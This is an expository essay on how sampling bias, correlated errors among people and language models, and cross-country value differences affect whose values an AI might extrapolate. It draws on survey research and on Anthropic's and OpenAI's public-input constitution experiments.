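*You know what's on our shopping list* (Nelson, 2014) describes a survey of 397 people about 18 common supermarket items. For each item, people said whether they had bought it on their last trip and guessed what percentage of the other respondents had. The true figure for laundry detergent was 42 percent, but buyers guessed 69 percent on average and non-buyers guessed 29 percent. Buyers guessed higher than non-buyers for all 18 items.

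Buyers therefore guessed 27 points too high on detergent, and asking more buyers would not have helped. Non-buyers guessed 13 points too low. Weighting the two groups by size gives a joint guess of about 46 percent, which is only four points too high. Most of the group bias has cancelled, and the remaining error corresponds to humanity-wide bias in this small population.

Across the 18 items, the average guess had a correlation of 0.95 with the true percentage. A correlation this high shows that the crowd put the items in nearly the right order with roughly the right spacing, but not that its guesses were close to the true percentages. Adding 10 points to every average guess would leave the correlation unchanged.

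The question also made it easier for errors to cancel. People seem to have guessed everyone else's shopping from their own, and the average of everyone's own shopping is the number they were trying to guess, so each biased guess contained a little true information. Reasoning from themselves would not have helped the same people guess the length of a border.

### Seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues paid 144 students at ETH Zurich for accurate answers to six questions about geography and crime. The students worked in groups of 12, in separate cubicles, and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average answer, every member's answers, or nothing, depending on the question.

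The students shared an error before anyone influenced them. Many got the order of magnitude wrong, and a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary average. For the population density of Switzerland, that average was 2,644 people per square kilometer, when the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives huge ones less influence. For Switzerland's density, it was 132. By this measure, the 144 students were too low on all six questions, by 12 to 55 percent. For example, their joint answer for the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy was 338 kilometers, when the true length is 734. Another 144 students from the same university would probably have repeated the larger misses.

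When students could see one another's answers, the answers converged, but the group's error hardly changed. An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use shows how this can happen:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the group's average + spread of the members' answers

The ten designers' average squared error is 429. This is the sum of the squared error of their average (361) and their spread (68), which is the average squared distance from the group's average. If they all moved to their average, the 68 would disappear and the 361 would remain. A person may be right to listen to the group even if the group gains nothing from it.

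Students who saw others' answers also became more confident than students who didn't. But the truth ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of answers, so an outsider looking at them would have been more easily misled.

The joint error fell slightly only in groups that saw just the average. Most guesses were too low, and the ordinary average shown to these groups was much too high, so seeing it pulled their guesses up.

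Other researchers thought influence could be useful. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work by Rowe, Wright and McColl, who found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments made estimates more accurate. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with a total of 2,885 people. They concluded that the effect depends both on how concentrated influence is in a few members and on how the first estimates are distributed, and that neither alone predicts it. Results from the Swiss questions suggest why. The ordinary average of the first estimates was closer to the truth than an individual estimate in only 21 percent of cases, so a group would often have done better by following one random member than by following its average. The reverse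 is true when errors are symmetrical.

### Arguing in small groups

The Zurich students exchanged numbers but not reasons, whereas Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people talk in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. The audience then split into groups of five, which had a minute each to agree on answers to four of the questions. Afterward, everyone answered all eight alone again.

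The average of all 5,180 first answers had 52 percent less error than a typical individual's answer. But when four groups of five people talked and each agreed on an answer, the average of those four answers had about half the error of the average first answer from 1,400 people who hadn't talked.

Second thoughts don't explain this, because on questions the groups had not discussed, people's second answers improved the crowd's average by less than 3 percent. Navajas and colleagues also tested seven simple rules the groups might have followed, such as taking the median or deferring to the most confident member. The answers the groups actually agreed on were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. In a laboratory repeat with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. These self-reports are weaker evidence, but they fit the other results.

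The agreed answers were less biased than the average of the members' first answers, so discussion reduced an error that averaging could not. Discussion also brought opinions within each group closer together and moved the groups further apart. The audience had formed its groups by a number on each answer sheet, so the groups differed only by luck at first, but they had acquired group biases after discussing each question for a minute.

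Navajas and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing the same number of people after the discussions. Taking each person from a different group gave 26 percent less error on average than taking all five members of fewer groups. This is the strongest experimental support for drawing a base from many groups, because the two methods used equal numbers of people who were otherwise alike. The answers of five people from five groups were also more accurate than the first answers of the entire auditorium.

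It also suggests how an AI could extrapolate people as if they had "grown up farther together" without giving them all the same errors. The AI could simulate many separate discussions and combine them only at the end.

### Polls with millions of answers

According to the history website History Matters, polls by the American magazine *Literary Digest* correctly predicted every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. In 1936 the magazine mailed out about 10 million mock ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. It forecast 54 percent of the vote for the Republican, Alf Landon, and 41 percent for President Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won 61 percent. A random sample of 2.4 million voters would have had a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

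*"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) shows that the magazine's poll went wrong mainly because Roosevelt's supporters tended not to send their ballots back. The evidence comes from a May 1937 Gallup poll that asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. The usual explanation is that the magazine took most of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, and so reached mainly the well-off. That is mostly wrong, because voters with telephones and cars had backed Roosevelt too.

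The magazine's editors had a clue to this in Chicago, where they had polled at least a third of the registered voters. Only about one in five of those polled replied, and the replies leaned Republican. An extrapolation project that invited all of humanity could also end up with an unrepresentative sample. Phlebas expected some people to refuse, and those who refuse to let an AI model their minds may well have different values from those who agree.

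Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination failed in the same way in 2021, despite better methods. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of them with official counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A survey of Facebook users by the Delphi research group collected about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May, it estimated that 70 percent of adults had received at least one dose, while the CDC's figure was 53 percent (Harvard Gazette, *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say*, 2021). The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos poll, with only about 1,000 responses each time, was about four points too high.

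### Why a small imbalance does so much damage

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the gap between a sample's average and the average of the population it comes from:

error = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers across the population. The important term is r, the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. If vaccinated people are a little more likely to respond, r is a little above zero.

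The formula comes from assigning everyone in the population a 1 if the sample includes them and a 0 if it doesn't. The gap between the two averages equals the covariance of these ones and zeros with people's answers, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, which here are σ and √(f(1 − f)). Dividing the second by f gives the formula's middle term. The derivation uses only algebra, so the formula holds however people entered the sample, as long as they answer truthfully.

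The Facebook survey reached roughly one American adult in a thousand each week, which makes the middle term about 32. With 53 percent of adults vaccinated, σ is about 0.5. An error of 0.17 therefore requires an r of only about 0.01, a correlation so weak that most researchers would ignore it.

A simple random sample of n people typically misses by about σ/√n. Setting this equal to the error in Meng's formula gives the number of randomly chosen people who would have been as accurate:

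effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × r²)

For the Facebook survey in May, the effective sample size is about nine. Bradley and colleagues put it below 10 in April as well, a reduction of more than 99.99 percent from the apparent sample size. Meng had found a similar reduction in the 2016 US presidential election. For people saying that they would vote for Donald Trump, r was about −0.005, so answers from 2.3 million voters, 1 percent of the electorate, were only as informative as about 400 random ones.

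Random sampling works because it keeps r very small, typically about one divided by the square root of the population. For 231 million eligible voters that is about 0.00007, and a group of volunteers is unlikely to have an r that small. Nobody can calculate r from the sample alone, because everyone in it is coded 1 for taking part. The CDC's count showed that the vaccine surveys were wrong. Without it they would have looked very accurate, because their enormous samples gave them tiny margins of error.

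Suppose that half of humanity volunteered for a base, and that the correlation between volunteering and the weight people give to farm animals was 0.05. The four billion volunteers' average would be about as accurate as that of 400 people chosen at random, which is still a good sample. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the volunteers' average would miss humanity's by one point. The designers' average of 41 misses humanity's 55 by 14 points, the typical error of a random sample of two people.

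A lottery of 400 people would match the four billion volunteers only if nearly all the winners took part. If half the winners refused and the rest were skewed the same way as the volunteers, the lottery would have the volunteers' bias plus the noise of a small sample. Meng's formula measures distance from the population's average, so it leaves out any bias shared across humanity.

### Balancing a sample, and what it misses

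Pollsters have two standard remedies. In stratified sampling, they divide the population into groups and draw a set number of people from each, so that no group is left out by chance. In reweighting, they give more weight to people from underrepresented groups after collecting the answers. If the groups end up with their proper shares, differences *between* them no longer distort the average.

Reweighting the responses could have led the *Digest* to predict the right winner. The magazine had also asked how people voted in 1932. According to Runestone Academy, an online textbook site, about 51 percent of respondents said they had voted Republican that year, compared with about 40 percent of actual voters. Reweighting counts each of these Republicans as roughly 0.8 of a person and each 1932 Democrat as 1.2. With weights like these, the poll would have given Roosevelt a majority in the Electoral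 College, though its estimates would still have been biased. This method assumes that Republicans who returned the ballot were like Republicans who didn't.

An imbalance in education, a measured trait, accounts for about three points of the Facebook survey's error, which was about 11 points in March 2021. That month, 39 percent of American adults had no education beyond high school, but the figure in the survey was 21 percent, even after its own weighting. These adults were less likely to have had a vaccine. Applying the Household Pulse's vaccination rates for each level of education gives an overall rate of about 50 percent for the Facebook survey's mix of education levels and 46 or 47 percent for the country's.

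Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race and still ended up 14 points too high, so something else caused the rest of the error. Bradley and colleagues suspect party loyalty and rural residence, among other traits. Neither of the big surveys recorded party loyalty, and Census agencies aren't allowed to ask about it. The Facebook survey used stratified random sampling, but it drew only from active Facebook users and could not control which of them replied. Stratifying does not correct for differences between people who reply and people who don't within the same stratum.

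Careful recruitment reduced error more than weighting did. Ipsos invited people by mail and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March surveys using only age and gender, to roughly imitate the Facebook method, its error rose from one point to two, still far below 11. But a small sample doesn't guarantee careful recruitment, and two of the three other small or medium online surveys they checked also missed the CDC's figure.

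A base balanced by country, age, sex and religion could still have the same problem. If everyone who agrees to take part is unusually comfortable with technology, and such people care less about farm animals than their neighbors do, the base will care less about farm animals than the world's population does. To correct for this, whoever chooses the base would have to think of that trait, measure it in the base and know how common it is in the world.

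### Crowds of AI models

An AI that extrapolates values would probably use the same model to simulate everyone in the base, so the model's mistakes could affect every simulation. Experiments on groups of language models show that averaging can do little to reduce such errors.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 freely available models on 529 Fermi questions, whose answers one can only estimate by rough reasoning. They collected 2.51 million answers and split each error into the model's overall bias, its average error on that question, and a remainder that varied from answer to answer. In the typical model, the error specific to the question made up 91 percent of the variance. Teams of 30 copies of one model had only 1.7 percent less error than a single copy. If the answers had been unbiased on each question,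 the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

Once Fortuna and Bertalanič accounted for a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors of its copies were almost uncorrelated. The copies shared a lean without influencing one another, like people from the designers' town voting in secret.

Debate didn't help the copies of the model as it had helped the audience in groups of five. Three rounds reduced the spread of answers within teams by 93 percent but left the question-specific error unchanged. In a second set of experiments, copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much as copies that saw their teammates' answers. This is probably because copies of a model have little new information to exchange, unlike people in a group, who know different things.

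Mixing different models helped a little. Teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 percent less error than teams made from each model alone, but no mixture did better than its most accurate member. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and with this corrected, they still tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

These were fairly small models, but better-known ones from competing companies also err together. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions that events had since settled, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective sample size, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the shared error may come from people. Human forecasts from before the launch of ChatGPT went wrong in much the same categories of question, with a correlation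 of 0.87 between the two patterns. Later human forecasts did not show this resemblance. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, but the problem may persist in better models. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite earlier studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors.

Adding people can supply the missing variety. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked 18 models to tell genuine news headlines from altered ones that swapped, for example, men and women or White and African American people. They compared the results with people's answers from an earlier experiment. Their measure of similarity, which has a maximum of 1, is higher when two judges tend to be right and wrong on the same headlines. It averaged 0.39 between people and 0.86 between models. Averaging eight judges raised accuracy from 55 to 61 percent for people, but only from 61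 to 65 percent for models.

The averages also kept the models' biases. Nearly all the models rated good news about White people as more believable than good news about African Americans, and so did their average. For altered headlines about men and women, only a minority of the models showed a statistically clear bias, but their average did too. Averaging probably removed noise that had hidden a bias the models shared.

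Mixed groups of four strong models and four people reached 68 percent accuracy when every member had equal weight, and they still favored good news about White people. When Abels and Lenaerts learned separate weights for each kind of headline, accuracy rose to 81 percent and most of that bias disappeared. People alone reached 75 percent with the same method. The method needs a set of headlines whose true status is known, to measure how reliable each member is on each kind.

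Models do better when the task is to report what a group thinks. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used 120 online comments, each rated toxic or not by at least 50 members of a group, such as women. They asked other people and AI models to guess what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. One guess from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own ratings. Adding more human guessers helped at first and then leveled off, because their errors were partly shared.

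This is encouraging for an AI that has to learn what its base currently values, since it might need to question only a few people. But the experiment treats the group's average opinion as the right answer, whatever its merits, so a perfect model of the designers' town would return 40. Amin and colleagues also found that letting models reason at length could make their guesses worse, which they attribute to the models drifting from estimating how people judge to applying a rulebook. In extrapolation, that would be a procedural error, and it would be hard to notice if the rulebook sounded wise.

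Interaction can also create a leaning that no member started with. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied copies of a model that met in pairs. Each copy chose one of two words, and both scored points if their choices matched. Each remembered its last five meetings. To study very large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every possible situation, then ran simulations from those records.

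Some groups amplified the preference of a single copy, some reversed it, and some developed a preference when single copies had almost none. With the pair "her" and "his", single copies of four models behaved almost identically, but in groups, copies of two of the models settled on "her" and copies of the other two settled on "his". Copies of Llama leaned toward "straight" over "gay" when alone, but toward "gay" in groups of six or more.

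Early luck often decided which word won in small groups, but the outcome became certain once the group was large enough. That size ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Neither word is correct, so the result is about preferences, not error. It is still a warning for extrapolations in which simulated people influence one another, because adding more people might make the result perfectly repeatable without making it more representative of what they each wanted at the start. The game rewarded agreement, though, and a simulation that didn't might behave differently.

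### From facts to values

The same arithmetic applies to values. Meng's formula, for example, works for any number that each person in a population has, including the moral weight they give to a pig.

The benefit of discussion is less certain to carry over to moral questions. Someone who knows the height of one tall building can improve four other people's guesses about the Eiffel Tower, because all five want the same number and can see why the comparison helps. Moral discussion may work this way when people disagree about whether pigs feel fear, or when someone's views contradict each other. But if all five start out indifferent to what pigs feel, perhaps none of them can offer a reason to care that the others would accept.

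Pressure to agree about values is probably stronger too. Lorenz and colleagues paid students only for accuracy, so the students had no reason to conform. The researchers presumed, but did not test, that people would follow one another even more where no correct answer exists. People often have something to lose by holding unpopular values, which makes that presumption more plausible.

The methods that removed the most bias required knowing the correct answers. Abels and Lenaerts could learn whom to trust because they knew which headlines were real. Anyone weighting people by the quality of their values would first have to judge those values, which is Phlebas's difficulty with choosing laureates.

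A project could borrow a check from pollsters by asking its base about matters such as family size or schooling and comparing the answers with reliable figures for all of humanity. Bradley and colleagues argue that a sample that fails on one question is not representative in general, so a mismatch would be a reason to distrust the base's average on farm animals as well. A match would be weaker evidence for trusting that average, because people with typical families and schooling could still have unusual values.

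## Surveys of how far values differ within and between groups

Whether random or shared error dominates in a base of ten depends on the between-group share, ρ. Social scientists have measured quantities very close to ρ, mostly using the World Values Survey, in which representative samples of people in dozens of countries answer the same questions about religion, family, politics and morals. The answers record what people value today, before any extrapolation. They show how much of the disagreement is between groups rather than within them, but they can't be used to measure a bias shared by all of humanity.

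### How much of the variation lies between countries

*Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries, which hold about 85 percent of the world's population. The questions included how important family is and how often people attend religious services. The researchers used the fixation index, a statistic from population genetics that gives the between-group share of variation for two populations.

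Suppose a third of the people in one country answer yes to a question, and two-thirds of the people in another do. Two people picked at random from the combined population will disagree 50 percent of the time, while two people from the same country will disagree about 44 percent of the time. Dividing the difference between these rates by the 50 percent gives the between-country share, about 0.11. Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged this share over all the questions.

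A gap of 33 points gives a share of only 0.11 because variation counts squared differences. If two countries lie equally far above and below 50 percent, the share is the square of the gap, so a gap of 10 points gives a share of 0.01. The table below converts some of the measured shares into gaps of this kind. The last column applies the crossover formula, (1 − ρ)/ρ, as if the two populations made up the whole world.

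| Populations compared | Between-group share | Equivalent gap on a yes-or-no question | Group bias dominates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of the United States | 0.01 | 10 points | 99 people |
| United States and Canada | 0.026 | 16 points | 37 people |
| United States and Great Britain | 0.046 | 21 points | 20 people |
| Regions of China | 0.05 | 22 points | 19 people |
| Regions of India | 0.11 | 33 points | 8 people |
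| United States and China | 0.150 | 39 points | 5 people |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 | 48 points | 3 people |
| Sweden and Colombia | 0.261 | 51 points | 2 people |

A country tends to be further from the average of all countries than from the midpoint between itself and one other country. For countries picked at random, using that average instead of the midpoint would roughly halve the team sizes in the last column.

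An American company that hired from every part of the United States would remove very little group bias, because American regions differ little from one another. Hiring abroad would remove more, and the choice of countries matters. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, at 0.115 and 0.102, but further from each other than either is from the United States. Adding a Swede and a Colombian to an American team would therefore bring in two quite different sets of leanings.

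Bell, Richerson and McElreath made a similar calculation for neighboring countries in 2009 to study the evolution of altruism. In their model, competition between groups can spread altruism only if its benefit to the group, relative to its cost to the individual, exceeds (1 − F)/F, where F is the between-group share. This matches the crossover formula because both problems compare variation within groups to variation between them. Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* gives the ratio for the median cultural share as 14.15, which implies a share of about 0.066, and the ratio for genes as 311.5. If the world consisted of two typical neighboring countries, a team from one of them would need 15 members before its cultural leaning outweighed its members' individual differences.

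*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* measured the share of variation that lies between ethnolinguistic groups, rather than countries, and found shares within the range of earlier cultural studies. Those studies covered folktales, traditional songs, contributions to a shared pot in an economic game, and survey answers.

So most of the variation lies within countries. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached the same conclusion from three datasets, each with a different measure of values. The datasets covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most, and took this to refute strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere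 gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values seemed good candidates for values shared within a culture but not across cultures.

A small group's values would come close to humanity's current views on the values that nearly everyone ranks highly, but a homogeneous group is more likely to differ from humanity on obedience and conformity.

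These shares could be too low as measures of what would survive extrapolation. People misread questions, answer carelessly and change their minds from week to week, and all of this counts as variation within a country. If the measured share is 0.1 but half of the variation within countries is such noise, the share without the noise would be 0.18, and group bias would dominate in groups of five or more, instead of ten or more.

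These estimates could also be too high. People in some cultures tend to choose the extreme ends of a scale, whatever the question. To guard against this, Muthukrishna and colleagues merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important", but this also hid real differences of degree. Their statistic also compares whole distributions of answers, so if one country is polarized and another is moderate, the share will be above zero even if the two have the same average. An AI that averaged people's views would then get the same answer from either country.

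### What a small share does to a team of a hundred

Even if only 2 percent of the variation in a value lies between groups, the choice of group matters when an AI consults a team of a hundred people, because averaging their answers removes most of the 98 percent that lies within groups. The choice hardly matters when the AI consults a single person.

Suppose that people's quirks typically move their answers by 20 points on the designers' scale. With a between-group share of 2 percent, a group's leaning is typically only 2.9 points. But averaging the answers of a hundred members reduces the typical error from quirks to 2 points, which is smaller than the error from the group's leaning.

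The crossover comes at 49 people, compared with 19 for a share of 5 percent and nine for 10 percent. With ten people, individual quirks typically shift the average by 6.3 points. The typical shared leaning is 4.6 points at a share of 5 percent and 6.7 points at 10 percent, so for a group of ten the two errors are similar in size over much of the range that surveys have found between countries. A company with hundreds of employees has far more people than the crossover number at any of these shares.

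The leaning may still be small in absolute terms. An error of 2.9 points on a 100-point scale might be tolerable, in which case nobody would need to draw the team from a wider population to remove it. When ρ is small, a big team is likely to be less wrong than a random person, even though almost all of its remaining error is shared.

### Why people overlap and averages do not

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, argued that social scientists exaggerate the differences between groups by reporting only gaps between averages. They used answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries on 22 measures, including basic values, trust in strangers, trust in science, and attitudes to sexual behavior, dishonesty and domestic violence. For each measure, they calculated how much the distributions of answers overlapped between every pair of countries.

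The responses from two countries overlapped by 84 percent on average. Yemenis, for example, scored higher than Americans on trust in science. The difference was far too large to be chance, but 80 percent of the responses were common to both countries. The gap between two countries' medians averaged 14 percent of the length of the scale. Groups within the survey's other categories were more alike. The overlap was about 96 percent between income groups, education levels and age groups, 97 percent between women and men, and 91 percent between religious denominations.

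After a rough conversion, these figures agree with the small shares other researchers found. The average gap between two countries was 0.39 times the typical spread within a country. If countries' averages follow a bell curve, the average gap between two of them is about 1.13τ, so τ is about 0.35σ and ρ is about 0.11. The crossover is then between eight and nine people.

Depending on the measure, the average overlap between countries ranged from 90 percent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.05 and a crossover of 20 people, to 71 percent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3 and a crossover of two. The extreme case was the morality of personal and sexual behavior, such as abortion and homosexuality. On a 10-point scale of how justifiable such behavior is, the average was 1.6 in Pakistan and 6.7 in the Netherlands, and the least similar pair of countries had an overlap of 6 percent.

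Hanel and colleagues are right that the overlap between groups reveals something that averages leave out. It shows that an American who meets a Yemeni should expect few surprises in the Yemeni's views on science, and that most of the world's disagreement is among people who live near one another. An AI that consulted only one person would gain little from choosing that person's country carefully.

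But group averages overlap less than individuals do. Suppose the people of two countries overlap by 84 percent in their values. If an AI repeatedly draws ten people from each country and averages their answers, the two sets of averages will overlap by only 52 percent. With a hundred people from each, the overlap falls to 4 percent. The distance between the countries stays the same, but differences between individuals cancel out in the averages. An AI that acts on a large group's average will therefore act differently depending on the group, even when most members of one group have values that are also common in the other.

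### From countries to a team of designers

A country's population is a poor proxy for ten people who build an AI. Most people belong to a country by birth, and they include farmers, priests and pensioners. The designers chose their profession and were hired by a company, and they probably have similar educations and incomes.

In the surveys, by the same conversion, education, income and age each account for less than 1 percent of the variation in values, and religion for about 4 percent. If the leanings associated with each simply added to those of the country, a team whose members matched on all of them would have a between-group share of about 0.17, and group bias would dominate from five people on instead of nine. That share is probably too high for these categories, since religion and country overlap.

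The averages also hide some larger gaps. On the 10-point scale, people with no formal education rated sexual behavior 2.5 on average, and people with university degrees rated it 3.9. Those born after 1990 cared much more about adventure and risk than those born in 1946 or earlier, and the two groups overlapped by only 65 percent. A young, highly educated team might lean noticeably toward permissiveness and risk, and a leaning toward risk is worrying in people designing an AI that could shape the future.

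The more important influence may be selection by values, which no demographic category captures. People may join an AI project because of what they already value, and founders may hire those who agree with them. In the earlier example, hiring of that kind raised the share from 0.1 to 0.55. A survey of countries cannot show whether something like this happens in AI companies, which would require asking the people who work on AI.

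### How people who build AI differ from the public

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked a representative sample of 743 Americans, as well as 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners, how important they found values such as fairness, privacy and transparency in AI systems. The practitioners considered these values less important than the public did and emphasized different ones. Women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than other groups did.

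The study is small, with 175 practitioners, but it compares the groups' values directly. Even so, a stated priority can depend on a factual belief. An engineer who thinks a company can't explain how its model works without making the model much worse may rate transparency low for that reason, and might rate it as highly as anyone if there were no such tradeoff.

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found much wider gaps, though mostly in expectations. It surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Fifty-six percent of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Sixty-four percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of the experts.

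Experts and the public could give these answers even if they wanted the same future. Someone who expects mass unemployment and someone who doesn't may care equally about people who lose their jobs. The two groups also have different stakes, because people who are paid to build AI may well expect to gain from it. The gap nearly disappeared when Pew asked about something closer to a value. On that question, 57 percent of the experts and 55 percent of the public said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

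The distinction matters for extrapolation because an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more would presumably give both groups the same facts. Suppose nine of the 14 points between the designers' 41 and humanity's 55 come from a false belief that pigs feel little pain. Accurate information could remove those nine points and leave a gap of five. Surveys that mix values with forecasts will therefore overstate the group bias that would remain after extrapolation, at least if people accept the facts they learn.

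A larger survey of the American public shows the same mixture. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a survey of 51,993 Americans that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026. The survey included people who never use AI and weighted the answers by age, sex, education and race. Seventy-one percent wanted regulation of AI, and 15 percent trusted AI companies to manage what they build.

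Respondents chose their three greatest hopes from a list of 17, and 48 percent included curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. The most common fear was losing jobs, at 64 percent, followed by becoming unable to think without AI, at 56 percent. People worried more often about criminals and governments misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

Hoping for a cure for cancer is close to a value, and most AI designers probably share it. Distrust of companies is mostly a belief about how companies behave. It is still relevant to who should be in the base, because the public may accept that the designers want good things but doubt that they would notice their own mistakes or put anyone else's interests first.

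To separate values from beliefs properly, researchers would have to fix the facts in the question. They could ask AI researchers and the public how many lost jobs they would accept in exchange for halving deaths from cancer. If the two groups still gave different answers, that would be much better evidence that a group's values lean one way, though it wouldn't show which group was mistaken. Expertise alone doesn't settle that question, because AI researchers know more about AI while the public knows more about living with its consequences.

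### A thousand Americans and a constitution

AI companies already write down the values they want their models to have, and two of them have tested what happens when the public contributes. The first large test was *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. At the time, Anthropic was training its models with a "constitution" written by its employees, a list of principles that a model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. In the experiment, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's, and the researchers turned those with wide support into a second constitution.

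About half of the ideas and values in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality, and making AI accessible to people with different needs. It also tended, more than the company's version, to describe what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on a test covering nine categories, such as disability and physical appearance. So although about half of the written principles differed, the models' behavior differed fairly modestly. Either many of the differing principles called for similar behavior in practice, or the rest of the training mattered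 more than the principles.

All of the participants were American, so the exercise could correct the ways in which Anthropic's staff differed from other Americans, but not any differences between Americans and people elsewhere.

### A thousand people in 19 countries

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew participants from more countries. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people with the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States.

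Each participant looked at between five and 20 requests that a user might make, chosen because people might disagree about the best reply. For each request, the participant ranked four possible replies, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for judging the replies. OpenAI didn't ask participants to read the Spec, but it then gave the Spec to one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, and told the model to apply it when ranking the same replies.

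On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. People disagreed mostly over what a model should be willing to say, especially in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent and Anthropic's 50 percent measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI's rules were closer to the public's. The 80 percent is based on choices between particular replies, while the 50 percent is based on lists of principles, and people with different principles often make the same choice. If the 80 percent counts pairs of replies, a model that ranked them at random would score 50 percent. A more useful benchmark would be how often two participants agreed with each other. If that were also around 80 percent,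 the model would be about as typical of the group as one of its members.

As OpenAI points out, the Spec leaves much open, so the result also depends on which model interprets it. The ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with the participants partly because it had learned common preferences, and not because the Spec expressed them. This could make the Spec look more popular than it is. In an extrapolation, it would be procedural error.

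The exercise changed OpenAI's Spec. OpenAI looked for patterns in the disagreements in two ways. In one, a model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they raised agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher was better at seeing what people meant. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the AI to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher can read only so many responses, so this method would work less well with more participants.

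OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. It weighed public preferences against its safety policy and risks that a participant looking at one conversation would not see, such as mass political persuasion. It was least likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. The public advised, but OpenAI's employees made the final decisions. The employees' leanings could still affect which prompts people saw, how the researchers interpreted the answers and which proposals were adopted.

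### How much the wider sample helps, and who is missing

The benefit of using 19 countries depends on how evenly the participants were spread. Suppose a third came from the United States and the other 18 countries had equal shares of the rest. If the countries' leanings are independent, they cancel about as well as those of seven equally represented countries. With a ρ of 0.11 and a single person's expected squared error set to 1, group bias would contribute an error of 0.11 for a thousand Americans and about 0.015 for the mixed sample. Quirks would contribute only 0.001 in either case, so almost all of the remaining error would come from group bias even in the mixed sample.

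That calculation makes the sample look more representative than it was, because everyone in it had to read English. English readers in India or Kenya may be more like one another, and more like OpenAI's staff, than their compatriots are. OpenAI names this as a source of selection bias and also calls the sample small relative to the world's population. For estimating a single worldwide average, the selection bias was a bigger problem than the sample's size. Adding another thousand English readers from the same places would have changed the average little, while adding a few hundred people who read only Hindi, Swahili or Arabic might have changed it more. A larger sample would mainly help OpenAI see how the groups differ, which it says it wants to study.

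The participants also judged each reply in isolation. They could say they wanted a model to write erotica without considering how to keep it from children. OpenAI acknowledges that better methods would give people more context and time to deliberate. It did not go back to ask the participants whether they approved of its proposed changes. The exercise therefore measured people's initial preferences, not the better-informed and more considered ones that CEV would use.

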